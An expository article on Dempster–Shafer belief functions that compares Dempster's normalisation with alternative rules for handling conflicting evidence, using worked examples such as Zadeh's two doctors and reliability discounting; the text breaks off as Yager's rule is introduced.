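# Alternatives to Dempster's normalisation for combining conflicting evidence, and what each assumes about the frame of discernment

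## Frames, masses and conflict: the background

The theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, is a mathematical framework for representing uncertain evidence and combining it across sources. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced its main ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended them in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. It differs from ordinary probability theory mainly in that a source can support a group of possible answers without dividing the support among them. For example, a laboratory smear may show that an infection comes from some gram-negative bacterium without showing which one. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, argued that belief functions describe such evidence better than a probability spread evenly over the candidates, because an even spread looks the same whether the physician knows the candidates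 are equally likely or knows nothing about them.

When two sources support sets of answers that have no member in common, part of their combined support belongs to no answer. Dempster's rule deletes that part and scales up the rest. The many proposed replacements differ in where they put the conflicting support. The choice usually depends on assumptions about the sources and about whether the list of possible answers is complete.

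### The frame of discernment

A frame of discernment, written Θ, is a finite list of possible answers to one question. In Gordon and Shortliffe's example, a physician considers four possible causes of a patient's cholestatic jaundice: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. The standard theory assumes that the answers are exclusive, meaning that no two are true together, and exhaustive, meaning that at least one is true.

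Either exclusivity or exhaustiveness can fail without the other, though authors often state the two assumptions together. A patient with both hepatitis and gallstones violates exclusivity, although both diseases are on the list. If a drug reaction causes the jaundice, exhaustiveness fails, but the four listed diseases may still exclude one another. Gordon and Shortliffe remark that jaundice has more than four causes and that they cut the list for simplicity. An Australian defence report, *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), includes exclusivity in its definition of a frame and introduces exhaustiveness separately.

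One way to restore exclusivity is to treat every combination of diseases as a separate answer. Gordon and Shortliffe calculate that a diagnostic program covering about 600 diseases would then need a frame of 2⁶⁰⁰ answers. They prefer to sort the diseases into groups whose members exclude one another and give each group its own frame. Neither repair accounts for a disease that nobody thought of. A physician can look for overlaps by going through the list, but to find a gap they must know of a disease that is not on it.

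Under the closed-world assumption, the true answer must be in the frame, while under the open-world assumption it may lie outside. In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a practitioner's guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) describe the closed world as the traditional setting and add that people rarely know all the possible outcomes beforehand.

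### Mass, belief and plausibility

A frame Θ with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty set ∅ and Θ itself. A mass function m assigns each subset a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to 1. The mass m(A) measures support for the claim that the true answer is in A, but not for any narrower claim. A subset with positive mass is called a focal set.

Suppose a test supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6 but does not distinguish between them. Then m({hepatitis, cirrhosis}) = 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to Θ, since the test gives no reason to assign it to a smaller set. The two focal sets are {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and Θ.

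The belief of a set A is the total mass on non-empty subsets of A, which is the support that already commits the source to A. The plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap A, which is the most support A could end up with if further evidence narrowed things in its favour. In symbols:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

For the test result above:

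| Set | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {hepatitis, cirrhosis} | 0.6 | 1 |
| {hepatitis} | 0 | 1 |
| {gallstones} | 0 | 0.4 |
| {gallstones, pancreatic cancer} | 0 | 0.4 |

A probability function would have to give the remaining 0.4 to gallstones and cancer, which would treat partial support for one pair of diseases as evidence for the other pair. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, makes the same point with a murder case. A witness whom the investigator thinks 70% reliable testifies that the killer is male. Someone who starts from even odds on the killer's sex gets a probability of 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 that the killer is male. The belief-function answer is 0.7, because an unreliable witness gives no information and the other 0.15 comes only from the even odds.

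Total ignorance is the mass function with m(Θ) = 1. Every smaller set then has belief 0, and every non-empty set has plausibility 1. Smets argues for this choice using three slips of paper, labelled A, B and C. Each has a proposition on it, exactly one of which is true, and you have not read any of them. By symmetry you believe each to the same degree α. Smets adds that you have no more reason to believe C than to believe "A or B", so "A or B" also gets α. But the belief in the union of two disjoint sets is at least the sum of their separate beliefs, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. A Bayesian would reject the claim that "A or B" gets the same degree of belief as C, because two of the three slips are more likely to include the true proposition than one is.

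Under the closed-world assumption, m(Θ) = 1 represents total ignorance about which answer in the frame is true, but certainty that one of them is. The empty set corresponds to "none of the listed answers", which is false by definition when the list is exhaustive. Gordon and Shortliffe therefore require m(∅) = 0, but Smets drops this requirement.

### Combining two sources

Conjunctive combination takes every focal set B of the first source and every focal set C of the second, multiplies their masses, and gives the product to the intersection B ∩ C:

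m∩(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

Gordon and Shortliffe add a second observation to the jaundice case. It counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, so they assign 0.7 to {cirrhosis, gallstones, pancreatic cancer} and 0.3 to Θ.

| | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}: 0.7 | Θ: 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.6** | {cirrhosis}: 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.18 |
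| **Θ: 0.4** | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}: 0.28 | Θ: 0.12 |

Neither observation singled out cirrhosis, but together they give it a belief of 0.42. The operation is attractive because it narrows the possibilities in this way. All four intersections are non-empty, so no mass falls on the empty set.

A third observation then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, with 0.2 on Θ. The intersection of {hepatitis} with {cirrhosis} is empty, and so is its intersection with {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}. The products are 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336 and 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, which sum to 0.56. That total is the conflict mass:

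κ = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

Multiplying masses makes sense only if the sources are independent, and taking intersections makes sense only if both are reliable. Independence is easy to misjudge. In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel contrasts two X-rays from a single session with an X-ray and a laboratory test. The laboratory test adds new evidence, but the second X-ray repeats the evidence of the first, so multiplying their masses would count the same evidence twice.

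### The two doctors

In the standard test case, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors examine the same patient. In the version given in *Zadeh Example*, a worked case for a statistical software package, the first doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to brain tumour. The frame is {meningitis, concussion, brain tumour}. Each doctor's mass function has two focal sets, so combining them involves four products of masses.

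| First doctor | Second doctor | Intersection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Concussion, 0.99 | ∅ | 0.9801 |
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 | ∅ | 0.0099 |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Concussion, 0.99 | ∅ | 0.0099 |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Tumour, 0.01 | {tumour} | 0.0001 |

The first three products sum to the conflict mass, κ = 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is the only mass assigned to a diagnosis, and both doctors thought that diagnosis very unlikely.

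The extreme figures are not essential. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2017) uses 0.9 and 0.1 in the same pattern, and κ is still 0.99. It matters more that neither doctor puts any mass on Θ or on a pair of diseases. The first doctor therefore gives concussion a plausibility of exactly 0, and the second gives meningitis exactly 0. Each has declared the other's preferred diagnosis impossible, which is a much stronger claim than calling it unlikely.

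The example also assumes that the diagnoses are mutually exclusive. If a patient can have meningitis and concussion at once, the 0.9801 is support for having both, so there is no reason to count it as conflict. Martin describes a family of methods that drop this assumption and allow overlaps between answers to be answers too.

### One formula for many rules

Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe (2002), in *Belief function combination and conflict management*, proposed a general form that covers many of the alternatives to Dempster's rule, and their *Reply to the Comments of R. Haenni* of the same year restates it. Each set keeps its conjunctive mass and receives a share of the conflict:

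m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) · κ, with the shares w(A) summing to 1

The empty set needs a line of its own. Conjunctive combination has already put κ there, so applying the formula to ∅ as it stands would count the conflict twice, and the masses would sum to 1 + κ. *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* therefore sets m(∅) = w(∅) · κ and keeps the formula above for non-empty sets. With that correction, choosing a rule amounts to choosing w. Four choices give rules that Dempster, Ronald Yager, Didier Dubois with Henri Prade, and Philippe Smets proposed:

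| Rule | Where the conflict goes |
| --- | --- |
| Dempster | w(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − κ) for every non-empty A, and w(∅) = 0 |
| Yager | w(Θ) = 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | each conflicting product goes to the union of the two sets that produced it |
| Smets | w(∅) = 1 |

Dempster's line is equivalent to the familiar division by 1 − κ, because adding κ · m∩(A) / (1 − κ) to m∩(A) gives m∩(A) / (1 − κ). Yager's and Smets's shares are the same for every input, but Dubois and Prade's depend on which pairs of sets conflict, so they cannot be calculated until both mass functions are known.

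The weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so, as *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* notes, there are infinitely many possible rules. The formula is useful for comparing them, but it gives no reason to prefer one w to another. Lefevre and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights takes extra information and that the general operator is not associative, so the result can depend on the order in which the sources are combined. They also report that tuning the weights significantly improved correct classification in a pattern-recognition problem. This is a reason to tune them when labelled cases are available, but there are none for the two doctors.

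Some proposals change what goes into the combination instead of redistributing κ afterwards. The oldest method is discounting, which multiplies a source's masses by a reliability r between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining 1 − r to the whole frame, Θ. Because Θ intersects every non-empty set, the mass moved there conflicts with nothing. If both doctors get r = 0.9, κ falls from 0.9999 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.81. Other proposals average the sources first or add an answer to the frame. The distinction between these methods and redistribution is not sharp, since Lefevre and colleagues proved that one can derive weights w from a given set of discounting coefficients and the mass functions involved.

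### Where conflict comes from

A large κ can have several causes, and they call for different treatment.

A source may be unreliable, for example because one doctor misread a scan. Daniel adds a less obvious case, in which both doctors are competent but the recorded masses do not match their opinions, because the doctors did not understand what a mass means or the person recording the masses misunderstood the doctors. Daniel's revised figures put 0.10 on the whole frame for one doctor and 0.14 for the other, with the second doctor also putting 0.05 on a pair of diseases. By the definition above, κ is then about 0.77, which is still high, but neither doctor now rules out the other's diagnosis.

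The true answer may be missing from the frame. Here both doctors may have reasoned well and picked the nearest match on a list that did not contain the patient's disease. Lefevre, Colot and colleagues, in *A generic framework for resolving the conflict*, divide the rules along this line. If all the sources are completely reliable, they argue, conflict can only come from hypotheses that the frame leaves out, and this is the reading they attribute to Smets. Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule assume instead that at least one source is reliable, without assuming that anyone knows which. (Smets also allows a second reading of mass on the empty set, as a plain measure of disagreement.)

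The third cause involves no disagreement between the sources. Suppose two sources both put 0.5 on meningitis and 0.5 on concussion. Their mass functions are identical, but κ is still 0.5, because each source splits its mass between rival answers, and the products of masses on different answers go to the empty set. Martin calls this auto-conflict and notes that it never falls, and generally rises towards 1, as one adds copies of the same source. With three such sources κ is 0.75, and with ten it is above 0.99. Combining many hesitant sources will therefore give a κ close to 1 even if they agree completely.

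Martin concludes that κ is not a proper measure of conflict between sources. *Several shades of conflict* records a continuing dispute over his premise that two identical belief functions should count as free of conflict. A compromise is to divide κ into parts, and *Non-conflicting Parts of Belief Functions* (2015) describes how Daniel separates each source's internal conflict from the conflict between sources. For the two doctors, the internal part is small. Combining either doctor's mass function with an exact copy gives κ = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so the way each doctor spreads mass over different diagnoses cannot account for the κ of 0.9999 between them.

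The remaining explanations are a bad source or a missing disease. The product table cannot distinguish them, because a doctor who misread a scan and a patient with an unlisted disease can produce the same four numbers. Martin advises identifying which assumptions one can make about the sources and the frame, then picking a rule that fits them. This seems right, but the people combining the evidence may not know enough to do it.

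A useful test for any rule is to suppose that the patient has a fourth disease, which neither doctor listed, and check whether the combined result allows for it. Mass on {tumour}, on {meningitis, concussion} or on the whole of Θ supports only the three listed diseases, even when it doesn't specify which one. A second test is to suppose that the patient has meningitis and the second doctor is wrong. In that case, a rule that turns 0.9999 of the support into evidence for an unlisted disease will lead doctors to search for a disease the patient doesn't have.

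## Dempster's rule: deleting conflict and rescaling

The jaundice case ended with 0.56 of the combined mass on the empty set. The other 0.44 lay on sets of diseases that all three observations allowed. Dempster's rule removes the 0.56 and divides everything else by 0.44, so that the masses sum to 1 again:

m(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − κ) for every non-empty A, and m(∅) = 0

| Set | Conjunctive mass | After division |
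| --- | --- | --- |
| {hepatitis} | 0.240 | 0.545 |
| {cirrhosis} | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| {hepatitis, cirrhosis} | 0.036 | 0.082 |
| {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} | 0.056 | 0.127 |
| Θ | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| ∅ | 0.560 | 0 |

Dividing by 0.44 multiplies the mass of every surviving set by about 2.27, so hepatitis still has just under three times the mass of cirrhosis. Each set gains mass in proportion to its conjunctive mass, and a set with none gains nothing.

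The rule is associative, and a source that puts all its mass on Θ leaves the result unchanged. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) rejects the rule but lists these properties among its attractions, because engineers can add sources one at a time in any order.

### Why divide by 1 − κ?

The division comes from ordinary conditional probability. Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) starts with a probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each of its points to a set of points in another. For a witness, the first space contains two states, reliable and unreliable, and the mapping sends each state to a set of answers about the crime.

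Take Smets's witness, who is reliable with probability 0.7 and testifies that the killer is male. Suppose a second witness, reliable with probability 0.6, testifies that the killer is female. If the two witnesses' reliabilities are independent, there are four joint cases:

| First witness | Second witness | Probability | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reliable | reliable | 0.42 | a contradiction |
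| reliable | unreliable | 0.28 | the killer is male |
| unreliable | reliable | 0.18 | the killer is female |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.12 | nothing |

The first case is impossible, so we condition on the other three by dividing their probabilities by their total, 0.58. This gives the same masses as Dempster's rule: 0.48 to male, 0.31 to female and 0.21 to the whole frame.

Under normalisation, the conflict in this case counts as evidence against both witnesses. When their testimony clashes, the probability that the first is reliable falls from 0.7 to 0.48, and the probability that the second is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.31. So it is unfair to say here, as people often do, that normalisation ignores the conflict.

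The derivation assumes independence, which the products in the third column require. It also assumes that a reliable source supports a set containing the truth and that the truth is in the frame, since otherwise an empty intersection would not be a contradiction. Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003) distributes a joint mass over pairs of focal sets, drops the contradictory pairs and divides by the remaining mass. Dempster's rule is the special case in which the joint mass of each pair is the product of the two separate masses.

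Several authors have proved that only one combination rule meets a few formal requirements. They loosely call it "Dempster's rule", but Pichon and Denœux (2010) point out in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* that the proofs establish the uniqueness of the version without the division. The proofs therefore support multiplying and intersecting, which Smets also accepts, but not the division. The division has to rest on the conditioning argument, and so on the closed-world assumption.

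### Distinct evidence, and a frame fine enough for it

Multiplication counts each source's evidence in full, so the sources must not share any evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, says the general idea is not to count any elementary item of evidence twice, and agrees with Dempster that the real-world meaning of independence is hard to describe. Non-overlapping random samples from a population are clearly independent, while Dempster gives "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" as an example of sources that are not.

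Suppose two physicians each assign 0.7 to hepatitis and 0.3 to Θ based on the same scan. Dempster's rule gives hepatitis 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, although the scan supports it only to degree 0.7. The two assignments do not conflict, so a low κ does not mean that the rule was safe to use.

Daniel gives a less obvious case, in which several sensors measure the same characteristic of a product. Their results are not independent, even though no sensor influences another, because they all report the same evidence. A repeated positive reading is therefore not a second argument. Two military experts who watch an aircraft from the same hotel terrace also have highly dependent beliefs. If one of them instead watches a radar screen several kilometres away, their beliefs may count as independent.

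Identical belief functions do not show that their sources are dependent either. An anonymous reviewer once criticised one of Daniel's papers, taking two identical belief functions to be two copies of the same information. Daniel's counterexample is the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. A forecast from the day before, a postcard and a newspaper photograph might all indicate sunshine and still be separate evidence.

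Shafer also required the frame to discern the relevant interaction between the bodies of evidence, as quoted by Dezert, Wang and Tchamova in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*. This means the frame's answers must be fine enough to show how one piece of evidence bears on the other.

Suppose one test supports a bacterial infection to degree 0.8 and another supports a viral infection to degree 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 on Θ in each case. On the frame {infection, no infection}, the tests agree, and Dempster's rule gives a belief in infection of 0.96. On the frame {bacterial, viral, none}, they conflict, with κ = 0.64. The rule gives 0.44 to each kind of infection and 0.11 to Θ, so the belief in infection of either kind is only 0.89. The evidence is the same in both calculations, but the disagreement disappears on the coarser frame, so a frame can be exhaustive and still be unsuitable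 for the rule.

### Certainty from one part in ten thousand

In the doctors example, conjunctive combination leaves a mass of 0.0001 on brain tumour and none on any other diagnosis. Dividing by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001, gives tumour a mass of 1, even though each doctor gave it only 0.01. Meningitis and concussion get a plausibility of 0.

The exact size of the small masses doesn't affect the result. In *DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache replace the two 0.01s with arbitrary numbers ε₁ and ε₂ between 0 and 1. The conjunctive mass on tumour is then ε₁ε₂ and no other hypothesis has any mass, so normalising gives ε₁ε₂ / ε₁ε₂ = 1. They call this result absurd, and acceptable only if both doctors were already certain of a tumour.

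That claim goes too far. In one of their own test cases, both numbers are 0.5. One doctor has narrowed the diagnosis to meningitis or tumour, and the other to concussion or tumour, so if both are right, the patient has a tumour. Daniel defends the original result in the same way. He argues that it is natural if both doctors are reliable, because a tumour is the only diagnosis they agree on, even though some people find the result unintuitive. The logic is the same with 0.01 instead of 0.5, but it is much harder to believe that both doctors were entitled to rule out the other's diagnosis.

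The tumour diagnosis depends little on whether the doctors' evidence is independent. The 2003 paper on dependent sources allows the joint mass to be spread over the doctors' four pairs of diagnoses in any way that respects their individual masses. However it is spread, (tumour, tumour) is the only pair without a contradiction. If that pair has any mass, tumour ends up with 1, and if it has none, κ is 1.

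Zadeh's own objection was that the doctors' reports should not be combined at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 1980s paper that went online in 2013, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) call the validity of normalisation "open to question", particularly for probability distributions. They model evidence as a table with a row for each individual, a column for each source, and a set of possible attributes in each cell. Two sources can be combined only if some such table fits both and their entries overlap in every row.

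No such table exists if a focal set of one source is disjoint from every focal set of the other. This is true of the doctors, because {meningitis} overlaps neither {concussion} nor {tumour}. A table can also be impossible when every focal set overlaps one from the other source. Suppose one source gives 2/3 to A₁ and 1/3 to A₂, and the other gives 1/3 to A₁ and 2/3 to A₂, with A₁ and A₂ disjoint. In a table of three people, the first column has A₁ twice and the second has it only once, so at least one person has A₁ in one column and A₂ in the other. Dempster's rule would still combine these sources and give 1/2 to each set.

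The restriction is so strict that it would also forbid combining the two murder witnesses, although conditioning gave a reasonable answer there. Their reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 sum to more than 1, so any joint table must include cases where both are reliable. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different relational model, which treats masses as conditional distributions, and argued that in this model Zadeh's conjecture does not limit the use of Dempster's rule. The choice between the two models depends on what a mass describes. A contradictory row shows that something is wrong with the data if masses are proportions of one population recorded twice without error, but such rows are expected before conditioning if masses are probabilities that a piece of evidence is sound.

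### Small changes, large swings

Suppose the first doctor moves the 0.01 from tumour to concussion, and the second doctor changes nothing. The only overlap is now concussion, with a product of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The rule makes concussion certain, though the first doctor still puts 0.99 on meningitis. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, had already observed that Dempster's rule may give very different results for a zero and a very small value.

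Here M, C and T stand for meningitis, concussion and tumour:

| First doctor | Second doctor | κ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M 0.99, T 0.01 | C 0.99, T 0.01 | 0.9999 | T 1 |
| M 0.99, C 0.01 | C 0.99, T 0.01 | 0.9901 | C 1 |
| M 0.99, T 0.01 | C 0.98, M 0.01, T 0.01 | 0.99 | M 0.99, T 0.01 |
| M 0.98, C 0.01, T 0.01 | C 0.98, M 0.01, T 0.01 | 0.9803 | M 0.497, C 0.497, T 0.005 |
| M 1 | C 0.99, T 0.01 | 1 | undefined |

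No doctor in the table moves more than 0.01 of mass from the original opinions, but the favoured diagnosis changes from tumour to concussion to meningitis. In the fourth row, each doctor moves 0.01 to the other's diagnosis, and tumour falls from 1 to 0.005. If each moved just 0.00005, a finer difference than any physician can judge, tumour would still drop to about one half.

In the last row, the first doctor is certain of meningitis, so all the products go to the empty set and the formula gives 0/0. The rule gives certainty of a tumour when the first doctor's confidence in meningitis is 0.99, or even 0.999999, but gives no answer when it is 1. According to *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, rounding errors can also make the result unstable when κ is very close to 1, because a computer with finite precision is then dividing by a tiny number.

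### What later evidence cannot undo

If one source gives an answer zero plausibility, none of that source's focal sets contains the answer. Intersecting those sets with another source's focal sets cannot add the answer, and dividing by 1 − κ cannot make a zero positive. The answer therefore keeps zero plausibility, however many later sources support it and however strongly.

Suppose the patient has a brain abscess, which was not in the frame. After the two doctors have reported, someone adds abscess to the frame and orders a scan, which gives 0.999 to abscess and 0.001 to tumour. Neither doctor's recorded masses include a set containing abscess, so Dempster's rule deletes the 0.999 as conflict and again gives tumour a mass of 1. If the scan gave abscess the full 1, the conflict would be total and the rule would give no result.

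*FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the situation Zadeh and Ralescu singled out, where a focal set of one source is disjoint from every focal set of the other. The paper treats that situation as a sign of an open world. An answer that was possible according to one source becomes impossible in the combination, and no further evidence can correct this. So normalisation assumes that the list was complete at the start, and also prevents anyone from repairing it later without going back to the original sources.

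### A source that makes no difference

The doctors example invites the reply that nobody should use Dempster's rule when κ is 0.9999. Tchamova and Dezert built an example to block that reply. The frame is {A, B, C}, which could be three diseases, and the sources could be two doctors. The first doctor gives mass a to {A} and 1 − a to {A, B}. The second gives b₁ to {A, B}, b₂ to the whole frame, and the remaining 1 − b₁ − b₂ to {C}, where b₁ and b₂ are both positive. The intersections are:

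| | {A, B}: b₁ | Θ: b₂ | {C}: 1 − b₁ − b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **{A}: a** | {A} | {A} | ∅ |
| **{A, B}: 1 − a** | {A, B} | {A, B} | ∅ |

Adding the products gives a(b₁ + b₂) for {A} and (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂) for {A, B}. The conflict mass is κ = 1 − b₁ − b₂, so the rule divides by 1 − κ = b₁ + b₂. That factor cancels, leaving the first doctor's original masses, a for {A} and 1 − a for {A, B}.

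The result would be the same whether the second doctor put 0.1 or 0.9 on C. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source. They stress that the second source has no more effect than one that provides no information, even though both are assumed to be independent, equally reliable and informative.

Tchamova and Dezert also reject one defence of the rule. The first doctor gives C zero plausibility. If C is impossible, it drops out of the frame, and the second doctor's masses must be conditioned on {A, B}. Both b₁ and b₂ are then assigned to {A, B}, which is now the whole frame, so the second doctor is indeed ignorant about whether A or B is true. Tchamova and Dezert object that this treats the first doctor's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts only the second doctor's report.

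The defence is sound if the doctors' reports are taken literally. The second doctor's evidence bears only on whether the disease is C, and the first doctor has already answered that question with certainty. The asymmetry comes from the reports, since only the first doctor rules out an answer.

Tchamova and Dezert go on to state a theorem that the whole theory is contradictory, because it lets any single source rule out answers absolutely but breaks down when two sources together rule out every answer. This does not make the theory contradictory, since two sources that completely exclude each other's answers cannot both be reliable. The rule assumes that both are, so it is reasonable for the result to be undefined in that case.

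The example is still troubling, for a more practical reason. Suppose ten further doctors with independent evidence each put 0.5 on C and 0.5 on Θ. Together they give C a belief above 0.999, yet combining their evidence with the first doctor's report leaves that doctor's masses unchanged. Martin objects that normalisation hides the conflict and is therefore of interest only in a closed world where the sources do not conflict strongly.

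### Is the fault in the rule or in the model?

In several papers, Rolf Haenni developed the best-known defence of Dempster's rule, which is that the doctors example describes the doctors wrongly. Denœux summarises the general argument by saying that the problems often come from an incorrect or incomplete model, and that the rule often gives reasonable results when applied properly.

Defenders of the rule argue partly that Bayesian updating gives the same result. Suppose the three diseases start with equal odds, and two independent findings have likelihoods in the ratios 0.99 : 0 : 0.01 and 0 : 0.99 : 0.01 for meningitis, concussion and tumour. Multiplying the likelihoods leaves 0, 0 and 0.0001, and rescaling makes tumour certain. Skau and colleagues likewise compare Zadeh's example to a naive Bayes model, which multiplies probabilities as if the pieces of evidence were independent. Critics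 of the rule accept that the two methods agree in cases like this one. *Why Dempster's fusion rule is not a generalization of Bayes fusion rule* finds them compatible only when all the mass is on single answers and the prior is uniform or vacuous.

Anyone who rejects Dempster's rule because of the two doctors has the same reason to reject Bayes's rule, which few people would do. The comparison does not prove that the answer is good. A statistician who got this result would suspect the zeros, because real findings hardly ever make a disease strictly impossible.

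Dezert, Wang and Tchamova reply that opinions based on some evidence should be open to revision by other evidence, and that the theory's interpretation of evidence violates this common expectation. A defender can accept the expectation and answer that a doctor whose opinion is open to revision should leave some mass on Θ. Daniel's revised figures for the doctors do this, and with them Dempster's rule gives about 0.55 to concussion, 0.35 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour, even though κ is still 0.77.

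Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter by experiment. They built an electronic circuit, the Z-box, to combine two sources with the masses from Zadeh's example, and report that its output clearly invalidates Dempster's result. But the circuit combines its inputs as they designed it to, so its output counts against the rule only if the design correctly represents what it means for both doctors to be reliable, which is the point in dispute.

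### Discounting the doctors

Discounting is a systematic way to allow for the doctors' fallibility. It multiplies a source's masses by its reliability r and moves the remaining 1 − r to Θ. As with the murder witness, the source works with probability r, in which case its masses stand, and gives no information with probability 1 − r, in which case everything goes to Θ. Skau and colleagues take a weather forecast with masses of 0.5 on rain, 0.2 on "rain or snow" and 0.3 on the whole frame. At a reliability of 0.4, these become 0.2, 0.08 and 0.72.

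At r = 0.9, the first doctor assigns 0.891 to meningitis, 0.009 to tumour and 0.1 to Θ, and the second assigns the same masses with concussion in place of meningitis. Meningitis now gets 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, the product of the first doctor's mass on meningitis and the second's mass on Θ, and concussion gets the same by symmetry. Tumour gets 0.009² + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1, or about 0.0019, and Θ gets 0.1² = 0.01. These sum to about 0.19, and dividing each by this total gives the fifth row below.

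| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.00003 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |

Tumour leads only if each doctor is wrong less than about once in ten thousand cases. For any believable reliability, the rule gives the answer most people expect, that the patient probably has meningitis or concussion and the evidence favours neither. *Zadeh Example*, which follows Haenni's treatment, gets a similar result, with a plausibility of 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for tumour.

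*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when there is prior information about the sources' reliability, but objects to using it as an ad hoc repair after a bad result. The objection is right about the timing, because normalisation already responds to the conflict. If the analyst sets r = 0.9 beforehand, normalisation lowers the probability that the first doctor is reliable from 0.9 to about 0.47. Lowering r after seeing the conflict, and then combining, would count the same disagreement twice.

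Choosing r is the harder problem. The 0.9 in the table is illustrative, and meningitis and concussion get equal mass only because both doctors have the same r. The odds of meningitis to concussion are r₁(1 − r₂) : r₂(1 − r₁), so if the first doctor's reliability is 0.95 and the second's is 0.9, meningitis gets about 2.1 times the mass of concussion. A difference of a few percentage points, which may not have been measured, therefore decides which disease gets more mass.

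### Haenni against Lefèvre

Haenni's 2002 comments responded to the general redistribution formula of Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe. When Dempster's rule gives a strange answer, Haenni would keep the rule and correct the description of the sources, whereas Lefevre and colleagues would keep the masses as given and change where the combination rule assigns the conflict.

Their proof that discounting coefficients can be turned into redistribution weights makes the two approaches less different. For the doctors at r = 0.9, weights of about 0.469 on meningitis, 0.469 on concussion, 0.010 on tumour and 0.053 on Θ give exactly the discounted result. But the weights depend on the masses, so if the doctors change their opinions, the same reliability of 0.9 yields different weights. A doctor's reliability carries over to the next patient, which is a good reason to prefer Haenni's approach when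 there are records to estimate it from.

The translation does not always work in the other direction. Yager's choice of weights leaves 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 on Θ, with nothing on meningitis or concussion. No pair of reliabilities can produce this under Dempster's rule. Meningitis gets zero only if the first doctor's reliability is 0 or the second's is 1, and concussion gets zero only if the second's is 0 or the first's is 1. Both conditions hold only when both reliabilities are 1, which puts 1 on tumour, or both are 0, which puts 1 on Θ. So changing the rule allows conclusions that discounting cannot produce, whether or not they are useful.

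Discounting also handles the Tchamova–Dezert example better than Tchamova and Dezert suggest. Let a = 0.6 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1, so that the second doctor puts 0.8 on C. If the first doctor has a reliability of 0.9 and the second is fully reliable, C gets a mass of about 0.29 instead of 0. If the second doctor puts only 0.1 on C, with b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.4, C gets about 0.01. The second opinion now affects the result, and has more effect when it is stronger. With the ten extra doctors in place of the second, C gets about 0.99.

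However, the analyst has to know beforehand that the first doctor needs discounting. An analyst who treats that doctor as infallible will get the doctor's own masses back, whether the other evidence agreed or was overwhelmingly against them. The result therefore gives no warning that it is wrong, even if the defence accounts for the error. A simple remedy is to report κ next to the result, though hesitant sources can also produce a high κ without disagreeing. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, later proposed a combination method intended to keep conflict visible as a warning.

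Discounting cannot help when a disease is missing from the frame. It moves mass from the doctors' diagnoses to Θ, which contains only meningitis, concussion and tumour. An abscess therefore has a plausibility of 0, whatever reliability the doctors are assigned.

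## Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule: turning conflict into ignorance

Ronald Yager proposed keeping the conjunctive masses and leaving out the division. Under the rule in his paper *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987), every set smaller than the frame keeps its conjunctive mass, and the whole frame takes all of the conflict on top of its own:

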